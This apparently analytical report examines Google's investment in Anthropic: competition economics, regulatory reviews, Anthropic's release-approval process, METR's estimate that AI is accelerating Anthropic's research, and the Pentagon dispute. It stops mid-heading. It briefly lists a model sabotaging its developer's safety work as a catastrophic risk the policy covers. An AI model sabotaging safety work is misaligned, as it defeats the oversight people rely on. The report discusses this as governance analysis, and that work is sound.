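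Economists call the three in ten a diversion ratio, meaning the fraction of a product's lost customers who switch to a particular competitor. If the two products have equal prices, the pressure on Google's price is its stake times the diversion ratio times Anthropic's profit margin:

13.4% × 30% × 50% ≈ 2%

This has the same effect as raising Google's costs by 2% of the price. Companies usually pass on only part of a cost increase. In the simplest textbook case they pass on half, which would add about $1 to a $100 subscription.

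The 30% and the 50% are illustrative, since neither company publishes these figures. If 60% of Gemini's lost customers went to Claude, the pressure would be 4%. If Google's stake is closer to 10%, as it is when promised shares are included, the pressure would be 1.5%. If Google had bought all of Anthropic, the pressure would be 15%.

Some of the customers Google loses to Claude buy it through Google's own cloud marketplace, which may give Google a stronger reason than its stake to accept the loss. At the fee Reuters estimated, 16 cents per dollar, Google would collect $16 from a $100 subscription, while its stake would bring in less than $7 from the same customer.

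All of this affects how Google behaves. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so its directors gain nothing by letting Gemini take customers. At most, they would respond to Google, perhaps by raising Claude's price a little after Google raised Gemini's.

### Why control would matter more than a bigger stake

Now suppose that Google kept its 13.4% stake but could also set Claude's price. It raises the price, and Anthropic loses ten subscriptions together worth $500 in profit. Google's share of that loss is $67. If three of the ten customers move to Gemini, Google earns $150 from them, for a net gain of $83.

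If Google owned all of Anthropic, it would bear the full $500 loss and be much more careful. This is why, as Salop and O'Brien showed, a small financial interest combined with control can harm competition more than a complete merger.

If Google controlled Anthropic, it might prefer to hold Claude back and sell more Gemini, since it owns all of Gemini but only part of Anthropic. People who worry about Google's stake often imagine the opposite, an investor pushing Anthropic to release models faster. Holding Claude back could look like caution from outside, but it would do little for safety if Google released an equally capable Gemini in the meantime.

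Google's lack of voting rights and board seats matters more than whether it owns 10% or 15% of Anthropic. Without control, Google can act on its financial interest only through decisions about its own business, including those it makes as Anthropic's supplier.

### Would the stake slow a race between them?

The same reasoning applies to release dates. If Google could earn an extra $1 billion by skipping two weeks of safety tests on a new Gemini model, and $300 million of that came out of Anthropic's profits, Google's stake would lose about $40 million. Google would still be about $960 million better off. The loss on the stake would almost certainly not deter a company tempted to skip the tests for $1 billion.

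Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of an AI race in 2016. Several teams compete to build a very powerful system first, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions, which raises the chance of disaster for everyone. The model includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds if another team wins. More enmity makes the race more dangerous, because teams take greater risks to avoid losing.

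Google's stake should make it mind losing the AI race to Anthropic less, since it would own part of the winner. But Google would mind losing to OpenAI as much as before, and Anthropic would still get nothing if Google won.

Two of the model's other results suggest instead that Google's ties to Anthropic could make the race more dangerous. Extra teams can increase the danger, and Google's money has helped to keep Anthropic in the race. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a competitor is close has more reason to cut corners. Google learns a good deal about Anthropic by supplying it with chips and selling its models.

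The partnership has probably intensified the AI race, because the stake does very little to soften competition, while about $33 billion buys a lot of computing power. Google's early money likely mattered most. By May 2026 other investors were so eager that Anthropic could have replaced Google's contribution, but it was much less certain that it could have done so in 2023.

Many people who worry about AI safety would welcome a slower race, but competitors could break the law by agreeing to one. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Dario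 Amodei had written that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. The plaintiffs treat this as a sign that the companies knew about the legal risk.

Economists have found that stakes between competitors can help them keep an unspoken agreement not to compete hard, because an owner that breaks the agreement damages its own investment. A plaintiff could point to Google's shares as a motive to collude. The motive would be weak because Google receives so little of Anthropic's profit, and it would not explain why OpenAI or SpaceXAI joined in.

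### What the UK authority found

The CMA, the UK's competition authority, investigated whether Google could influence Anthropic, which is a separate question from whether the stake made Google compete less aggressively. Under UK law, the CMA can review a deal only if two businesses have come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", the ability to significantly affect another company's commercial policy without outright control.

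The test is broad because, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), influence can come from votes, board seats, supply contracts or financial dependence. For example, an investor might threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company changes its plans. The CMA may also consider whether a company has become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects conflict with an investor, in which case there would be no written demand.

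On 19 November 2024 the CMA decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no board seat, and Anthropic confirmed that, to its knowledge, none of its trustees had ever worked for Google. The CMA accepted that Google's right to be consulted on significant business issues could in principle give it some influence. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's.

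The CMA also looked at Google's expertise, because a company might follow the advice of an investor that knows the industry well. Amazon and several other shareholders had plenty of expertise too. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly about technical matters such as getting Claude to work on Google's systems. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests or that Google was trying to shape Anthropic's commercial policy.

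These documents are the best evidence available on how the two companies dealt with each other in private, but they mainly showed what Google had done, while the legal test concerns what it could do. An investor with influence may have no reason to use it while a young company is growing fast and both sides are making money. The CMA recognised this to some extent, describing the documents on Google's expertise as "not determinative".

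The decision also did not address the economics of silent stakes. Because the CMA found no material influence, it had no power to examine whether the partnership reduced competition. The effect on Gemini's price would not have counted towards material influence, because it does not depend on Google influencing Anthropic.

Much has changed since 2024. This table compares the main facts behind the decision with the position in December 2026.

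| In the 2024 decision | In December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google had no votes and no board seat | Still true |
| Google and other investors had rights to be consulted | The rights may have changed or ended |
| Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider | Google-designed chips make up 40% to 48% of Anthropic's computing commitments |
| Anthropic sold Claude directly and through Amazon as well as Google | Still true, and Microsoft sells it too |
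| Anthropic raised money from a range of investors | Still true, and it can now sell shares to the public |
| Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million | Almost certainly far higher |

The CMA's reasoning about shareholder power has held up well. Its reasoning about money was weaker in the spring of 2026, when Google was holding back $30 billion that depended partly on Anthropic's revenue. This was fairly close to the CMA's own example of an investor who could withdraw a loan. After the public offering, the remaining $10 billion gives Google much less leverage.

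The argument about chips has weakened the most. In 2024 the CMA could say that Anthropic had arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. Anthropic still uses several suppliers, but the harm from losing Google's chips would now go far beyond money. If the CMA reviewed the investment again, it would probably need to spend most of its time on Anthropic's reliance on these chips.

### The rights that US investigators found

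In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) uses information from the companies up to September 2024 and does not assess whether anyone broke the law.

The staff often described a right without naming the partnership, to protect business secrets. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff noted that companies had used these rights to varying degrees. The CMA's decision shows that Google had consultation rights, but the notice rights could belong to Amazon or Microsoft.

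A clause in at least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first.

If Anthropic had signed such a clause and wanted to try a powerful new model for a month on its own service, where its staff could watch closely for misuse, it would have to offer the model through the cloud partner at the same time or delay the launch everywhere. Anthropic could still withhold a dangerous model, but it would lose a sensible way to release one gradually. The FTC's account does not tie this clause to Google.

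The staff also flagged what they called "circular spending", in which a cloud company invests in a developer that has promised to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. According to public reports at the time, Google had invested $2.55 billion and Anthropic had committed to spend $3 billion or more with Google. Anthropic now owes Google Cloud at least $121.3 billion, nearly four times what Google has invested.

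One cloud company worked out that it was taking little risk, because it could resell the computing power or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. This supports the view that Google could find other uses for Anthropic's chips.

The FTC staff's findings on access to information are more worrying. Some cloud companies received their partner's confidential financial results, and at least one could see customer numbers from the partner's own service. One called its partnership a "crystal ball" for AI developers' future needs. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to use those outputs to train its own.

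Another company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. That sounds more like Amazon or Microsoft than Google, which already had Gemini. But any of the three could learn from a partner's sales figures which customers to approach and how quickly it needed to improve its own models.

The FTC's commissioners did not fully agree about the study. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in the FTC press release that such partnerships can create lock-in and expose sensitive information. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported only part of the work (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson replaced Khan as chair three days later.

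The study still shows what these contracts can contain, but it is a poor guide to Google's current terms because Google and Anthropic have signed far larger agreements since September 2024.

### The attempt to make Google sell its stake

The US Justice Department came closest to ending Google's investment, in a case about search engines. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and the text advertisements beside results. The department and a group of states then had to propose remedies.

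The plaintiffs' first proposal, in November 2024, would have banned Google from owning any part of a rival AI product that answers users' queries, including Claude. Google would have had to sell its Anthropic shares and make no similar investments. A chatbot can replace a search engine for many questions, so the plaintiffs feared that Google would use AI to protect the monopoly it had built in search.

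Anthropic objected to a forced sale in a February 2025 court filing, arguing that losing Google's investment could benefit OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to Tech Monitor. Anthropic had good reason to worry, because investors who bought Google's stake would have been paying Google and might have had less left to put into Anthropic. The stake was worth about $8.6 billion in March 2025, more than twice the $3.5 billion that Anthropic had just raised.

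On 7 March 2025 the plaintiffs withdrew the demand, explaining in the *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) that new evidence had shown a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". They asked instead that Google notify them before making such investments, so that they could review each one. They added that Google might still use its wealth to gain influence over AI companies.

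The law firm Mintz (2025) saw the change as consistent with the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI. The first proposal came in the last weeks of the Biden administration, so politics may well have played a part. Anthropic's objection could also plausibly explain the change by itself, because selling the stake would have hurt one of the few companies able to compete with Google in AI.

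Mehta was cautious about forced sales in general. In his September 2025 opinion (excerpted in Picker, 2025, *Antitrust*), he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and wrote that the plaintiffs had "overreached". His remedies mostly cover how Google distributes its products and what it must share with competitors.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give qualified competitors some of its search data at marginal cost and to let them use its search results for five years. Google can still pay to have its search or AI apps placed on devices, but those deals can last no more than a year, and it cannot pay phone makers to keep other companies' AI products off their devices. This last rule could help Anthropic, since a phone maker that takes Google's money can still offer Claude.

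Google kept its Anthropic shares and added to them the following April, but the case is weak evidence that the stake is harmless. The Justice Department dropped its demand for a sale because selling might do damage, and said it still worried about Google's influence. Mehta had to decide how to restore competition in search and did not need to rule on whether Google could influence Anthropic.

### Who could review the 2026 investment

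The UK, FTC and search-case findings all predate April 2026. US senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden also wrote to Google before then, in April 2025, to ask about its partnership with Anthropic. It is an open question whether any authority would have to review Google's later purchases.

US law generally requires companies to notify the government before a large purchase of voting shares, but it exempts purchases of non-voting shares, so a review of those is not automatic. The main US merger statute also makes an exception for shares bought "solely for investment", provided the buyer does not use them to reduce competition.

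The exception does not protect a shareholder permanently. The chemical company du Pont bought a large stake in General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and also sold it paints and fabrics. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the 23% stake was illegal because it had given du Pont an advantage over other suppliers. A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares but passed most of the votes to du Pont's own shareholders. In 1961 the Supreme Court rejected that plan and ordered du Pont to sell the shares, partly because its shareholders would still have had reason to vote in its favour.

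Like du Pont, Google owns part of a customer, but unlike du Pont, it has no votes. A US authority challenging Google's stake would have to base its case on the supply contracts or on the exchange of information that the FTC described.

The European Commission would find it harder to act than the UK regulator, because EU merger law covers deals that give a buyer "decisive influence", a stricter requirement than the UK's. In 2014 the Commission proposed extending its powers to smaller stakes, then dropped the idea. A decade later it declined to treat Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control. Google has fewer rights over Anthropic than Microsoft had over OpenAI.

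The UK's law is the best suited to a new review of the investment. Anthropic very likely now meets the revenue test, which was an obstacle in 2024, even though the threshold has risen from £70 million to £100 million. It earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and just 1% of that from British customers would be enough. The CMA would still have to show material influence, and Google's chips are a stronger argument for that than they were two years ago.

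The CMA normally has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counting from the later of the date of the deal and the date when the important facts became public. For Google's November purchase, that period runs until at least 20 March 2027. UK law lets the CMA treat a series of purchases made within two years as a single deal, so it could consider the April and November investments together.

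## Who decides whether an Anthropic model is safe to release?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe to release. The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards, although one kind of safety argument needs their approval. Investors have no seat or vote at any stage. Google may still have a right to be consulted if its 2024 side letter remains in force. It also has informal ways to learn about a model before the public does.

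### From the first tests to the final signature

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure, including which risks the company should assess and which safeguards it should apply as its models become more capable. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping people make biological weapons or sabotaging its developer's safety work.

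Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and the riskiest ones it uses internally. Its own specialists test the models and write the draft. Other employees look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any release that depends on it can go ahead.

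When Anthropic releases a model between two Risk Reports, it must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The officer's duties include approving releases, and the officer's approval is the only one the policy clearly requires for a model released between reports.

In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders. If he still has it, both people who sign off on releases are founders, and outside investors cannot outvote the founders.

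Google could perhaps take part informally at the comment stage, because the policy does not exclude investors from the trusted outsiders. Its AI researchers have the expertise, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic has asked them. Google could not be a formal external reviewer, because neither reviewers nor their organisations may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

The officer also reviews major contracts, including those to sell models through a partner, for consistency with the policy. This is a useful check on Google, which both invests in Anthropic and distributes its models. If Google asked for a clause like the one the FTC found, which stopped a developer from launching on its own service first, the officer could object before Anthropic signed.

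### What the board can do

After Amodei and the officer approve a Risk Report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Trust, along with their decision and the employees' comments, so the board receives the report after the decision has been made.

Commentators disagree about how clearly Anthropic told prospective shareholders who decides on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no "explicit mandate" in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on a release. Sharma (*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, 2026) thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, and wants investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target.

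Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, so Anthropic's directors could overrule Amodei on a release, whether or not the prospectus states this. The board must also approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Frazier's point still matters, because the policy does not require Amodei to ask the directors before an ordinary release, and they may learn of one too late to stop it.

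The policy does not mention the board's safety and risk committee, though that might be the natural place for directors to examine a release in advance. KSL does not describe the committee as having any power to stop a release. Neither of the committee's members, Narasimhan and Liddell, is an AI researcher, so they would presumably need technical help to challenge a test result.

OpenAI has published clearer rules on this point. Its chief executive, or someone he designates, also decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee in OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Most of the nonprofit's directors, though not the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sit on the commercial company's board, which could make them reluctant to use this power.

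Anthropic's employees may be better placed than its directors to notice a problem early. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it.

### What the Trust can do

Since April 2026, the trustees have gained the right to be briefed regularly on how Anthropic trains and tests its models, to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

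These rights help the Trust check information it receives second-hand. If a trustee suspected that staff had understated a worrying test result, the Trust could have an independent expert read the report with almost nothing blacked out.

The expert reviewers might not finish in time to affect a launch. Anthropic can send them a report up to a week after giving it to the board and Trust, and it then asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments could arrive 37 days after the board and Trust received the report, and the policy does not require Anthropic to hold back the model in the meantime.

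The trustees have the most power over a release when Anthropic argues that a dangerous model adds little danger because other companies' models are already just as dangerous. The policy calls this argument "marginal risk analysis". If it plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

Suppose criminals have a 1% chance of shutting down a large hospital network in a given year. Google releases a Gemini model that helps them, and the chance rises to 5%. If Anthropic then releases an equally capable Claude model, the chance might rise only to 5.5%, because most of the criminals are already using Gemini. Claude would add half a percentage point of risk in this case, but it would have added four points if Google had held Gemini back.

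Google can therefore affect a decision about Claude without contacting Anthropic, and could do so even if it owned no shares. A reckless Gemini release would make it easier for Anthropic to justify a reckless release of its own. The trustees could reject that justification without replacing any directors.

However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison with competitors plays a "major role". Amodei and the officer would probably decide, since they approve ordinary reports. If they concluded that the model was safe enough regardless of what competitors had released, they would not need the trustees' approval.

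### Where Google could get in

Here are the stages of a release, with the formal and informal access that Google has at each.

| Stage | Who takes part | Google's formal role | Google's informal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and drafting | Anthropic's specialists | None | Anthropic could ask Google's researchers for comments |
| Approval | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Possibly a right to be consulted | Conversations between executives |
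| Notice to the board and Trust | Directors and trustees | None | Little, since directors owe the company confidentiality |
| External review | Reviewers approved by the Trust | None | Whatever the reviewers publish |
| Launch | Anthropic and its cloud partners | Any terms in the sales contract | Preparing Google's cloud to run the model |

Google has a right to be consulted on significant business issues, which could well include the release of a major model, but Amodei would not have to follow its advice.

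Google probably learns the most about a new Claude model while preparing for its launch. For customers to use the model through Google Cloud on the day it comes out, engineers at both companies have to get it working there beforehand. Google's engineers would therefore know roughly when the launch was due and how much computing the model needed. They would not need to see Anthropic's safety tests, and knowing the launch date gives Google no power to change it.

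### The limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large organisations and around 40 smaller groups that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before criminals had a similar tool.

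Trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release. They did so as advisers; Anthropic says part of the Trust's role is to advise the board and leadership on how to reduce AI's risks. The policy did not include the trustees' rights to regular briefings and external reviews until 29 April, about three weeks after the announcement.

The case is encouraging but weak evidence of the Trust's power, because Anthropic's managers may already have preferred a limited release. A harder test would be a model that the managers wanted to sell widely and the trustees wanted to hold back, but no such dispute has become public.

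Google received Mythos along with other large organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. It had a good claim to access because billions of people use its Chrome browser and Android phones. Its stake in Anthropic does not seem to be why it was included, since Apple and the Linux Foundation also received the model.

Still, Google could try out a competitor's best model while most of the world could not. Google probably learned more about Claude's abilities this way than it would have through any ordinary shareholder right. Limited releases may often have this side effect, because the organisations that most need early access to a dangerous model include the largest technology companies, several of which both invest in Anthropic and compete with it.

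### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because faster research could bring the other dangers sooner. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

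Doubling the pace is a bigger change than it may sound. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold improvement overall. Double the pace means two such years in one:

9 × 9 = 81

Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 measuring this acceleration. They studied internal data and held about 15 interviews with employees. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

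According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, which would mean that without AI's help the scores would have grown only about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 1.9 estimate was sensitive to the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

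An estimate of 1.9 does not settle whether Anthropic has passed a threshold of 2, so the answer depends on who is judging. In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report had put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97.

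METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

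The public learned how the two versions differed because an outsider had read both. Even then, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Google is one of those developers, so Anthropic had reason to tell METR much more on this subject than it told Google, one of its largest shareholders. As a supplier, Google may know how many chips Anthropic uses, but that would not reveal how much of the research Claude does.

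On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. This was five days after METR published its findings and eight days before Anthropic priced its shares. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. An earlier amendment had warned only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

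METR's findings and the share sale may each have prompted the change. US law makes directors personally liable for material misstatements in a registration statement, which gave Anthropic's board a strong reason to check the wording. The policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer and does not require the board or the Trust to vote on whether Anthropic has met a threshold.

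Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models. The policy instead lists work that Anthropic plans to do, such as ambitious security research and keeping complete records of how it develops its AI. A pause would conflict with Anthropic's business plan. By Mowshowitz's interpretation of the October filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors unless it can use AI to improve its AI.

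One requirement becomes stricter, but it is unclear whether it applies yet. Anthropic must get an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, described this as a very high bar. On 9 November, the day before the filing, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this "uncertain". Anthropic could therefore argue that the review is not yet compulsory, because its research as a whole has met the threshold but none of its models has. The trustees could settle the matter by requesting a review.

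Anthropic has also promised to delay its models in two situations that depend on competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close to having one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risks are contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

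Google could keep either promise from taking effect. If Gemini is close to Claude in capability, Anthropic does not have a clear lead. If Google develops a highly capable Gemini model and cannot show that it is safe, Anthropic no longer has to match its other competitors' precautions, however good they are.

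## Has pressure from investors changed Anthropic's safety decisions?

No public evidence shows that Google or any other investor has changed one of Anthropic's safety decisions. Investors did press Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, but Anthropic kept the limits on military use that had caused the dispute. Investor influence is harder to rule out in its decision that February to drop a promise to stop training models it could not make safe. The change suited investors, but Anthropic also had competitive reasons for it, and outsiders can't fully separate the two.

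### What would count as evidence

Good evidence of influence would be a safety decision that changed in an investor's favour after the investor had asked for the change or made a threat, with no better explanation. Suppose Anthropic planned to hold back a model for three months, and a Google executive wrote that Google would postpone its next payment unless the model came out sooner. If Anthropic released the model two weeks after that message, based on the same test results, the message would be the obvious explanation. The evidence would be weaker if new tests had shown the model to be safer, or if OpenAI had just released an equally dangerous one.

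It is hard to tell which of Anthropic's decisions benefit Google, because Google owns both Gemini and part of Anthropic. It gains in some way from either an early or a late Claude release. Records of its contact with Anthropic therefore matter more as evidence of pressure than they would for most investors.

Timing alone is weak evidence that investors influenced a safety decision. Anthropic agreed or completed large financing deals in February, March, April, May and November 2026, so almost any decision it made that year came within about three months of one.

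A test that requires documented contact with an investor will miss some influence, because managers can guess what an investor wants. Without that requirement, though, nearly every profitable decision would look like a sign of pressure, because profitable decisions please investors.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model available on the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person approving each strike. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful uses." *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Pentagon officials considered Anthropic's exceptions unnecessary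 because both uses were already illegal.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should decide how the military could use Claude. If they had fully agreed about the law, Anthropic's exceptions would not have restricted the Pentagon. Under "all lawful uses", the government's lawyers would interpret the law, and a change in the law could widen what the military did with Claude. Anthropic's own terms allowed the company to object for itself.

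Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to meet the Pentagon's demands, or the Pentagon would cancel its contract and label it a "supply chain risk", a term usually meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The day before the deadline, Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", according to Fortune (2026). President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and OpenAI announced its own classified deal with the Pentagon. The Pentagon formally applied the label in the first week of March.

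Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of its annual revenue. The label was more dangerous because business customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Hegseth said government contractors would have to give up Claude even for work unrelated to the government. Amodei replied that the Pentagon's notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts (Fortune, March 2026).

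Google is also a military contractor. If the government had barred contractors from all business with Anthropic, Google would have had to choose between the Pentagon and a company it had invested billions in. Because Anthropic depends on Google's chips, the government could then have hurt Anthropic through Google. But Google said it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence and that Claude would stay on Google Cloud, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft To Continue Work With Blacklisted Anthropic On Non-Defense Projects*. Amazon and Microsoft gave their customers similar assurances.

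### What investors asked for

Investors had more than $60 billion at risk in Anthropic, half of it invested in February alone, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

Reuters also gives the fullest account of the investors' response. Amodei discussed the dispute with major investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq also contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. The investors wanted to prevent a ban covering all Pentagon contractors. Some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others thought he could no longer give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his position.

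These investors said they wanted a settlement, but Reuters does not report that any of them asked Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons or threatened to withhold money.

Amazon gave Anthropic little public help. Albergotti reported that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with Hegseth. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia sent a letter expressing concern about the label but did not name Anthropic. Investors who stayed silent did not necessarily disagree with Amodei, since one said that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing.

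Smaller investors were divided over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. For *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) interviewed six people who had invested in the company. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

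Another investor recalled that Amodei became visibly frightened while talking about the risks of AI at a dinner in 2023. This impressed the investor, who believed that language models would succeed only if people could trust them. Anyone put off by Amodei's fears could have invested elsewhere, so Anthropic's early backers were probably more tolerant of caution than most shareholders. The public offering has since added shareholders who never discussed these risks with him.

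None of these reports names Google among the investors who contacted Anthropic or the government about the dispute. Google's executives may have raised it privately, since the two companies signed their financing agreement that month.

By the standard above, investors applied some pressure but did not change the decision. This is good evidence that Anthropic can keep a safety limit when its backers are worried about the cost. But it was not a very severe test, because the investors disagreed with one another and the public liked what Anthropic was doing. Claude became the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store that week. Outsiders would learn much more from seeing whether Anthropic kept an unpopular limit that cost it a fifth of its revenue.

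### Google accepts the terms Anthropic refused

On 24 April Google announced that it would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Four days later, news outlets reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". More than 560 Google employees had just asked Sundar Pichai to refuse such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

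Google's classified contract with the Pentagon discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no veto over how the government uses its models, according to an anonymous source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI said it kept full discretion over its own. Google did have some limits, and in February it had left a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported.

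Google's deal made Anthropic's refusal less effective, because a military that can use Gemini needs Claude less. The Pentagon signed more agreements with AI companies in May and again left Anthropic out, according to DW.

There is no sign that Google used its shares or chips to push Anthropic towards the same terms. Google gained as a competitor from Anthropic's absence, but its stake would have lost up to about $5 billion on paper if the dispute had cut Anthropic's $380 billion valuation by a tenth. That is far more than the Pentagon contract was worth to anyone, so Google probably wanted the dispute to end and didn't much care which side gave way.

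### Two courts, two answers

In March, Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and ruled that it violated the company's rights under the First and Fifth Amendments, which protect free speech and fair legal process (Mills, 2026, *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use*).

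Lin's order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. But the government could not punish Anthropic by labelling it a security risk, ordering other agencies to cut ties, or telling contractors to end unrelated business with it (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

A month later, on 25 September, Anthropic lost a parallel case when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon had relied on a 2018 law about the security of government suppliers. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

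Less than two months before its public offering, Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal, although a settlement would have removed a risk that might worry new shareholders. This is modest further evidence that investors' wishes did not decide the matter.

### The promise to stop

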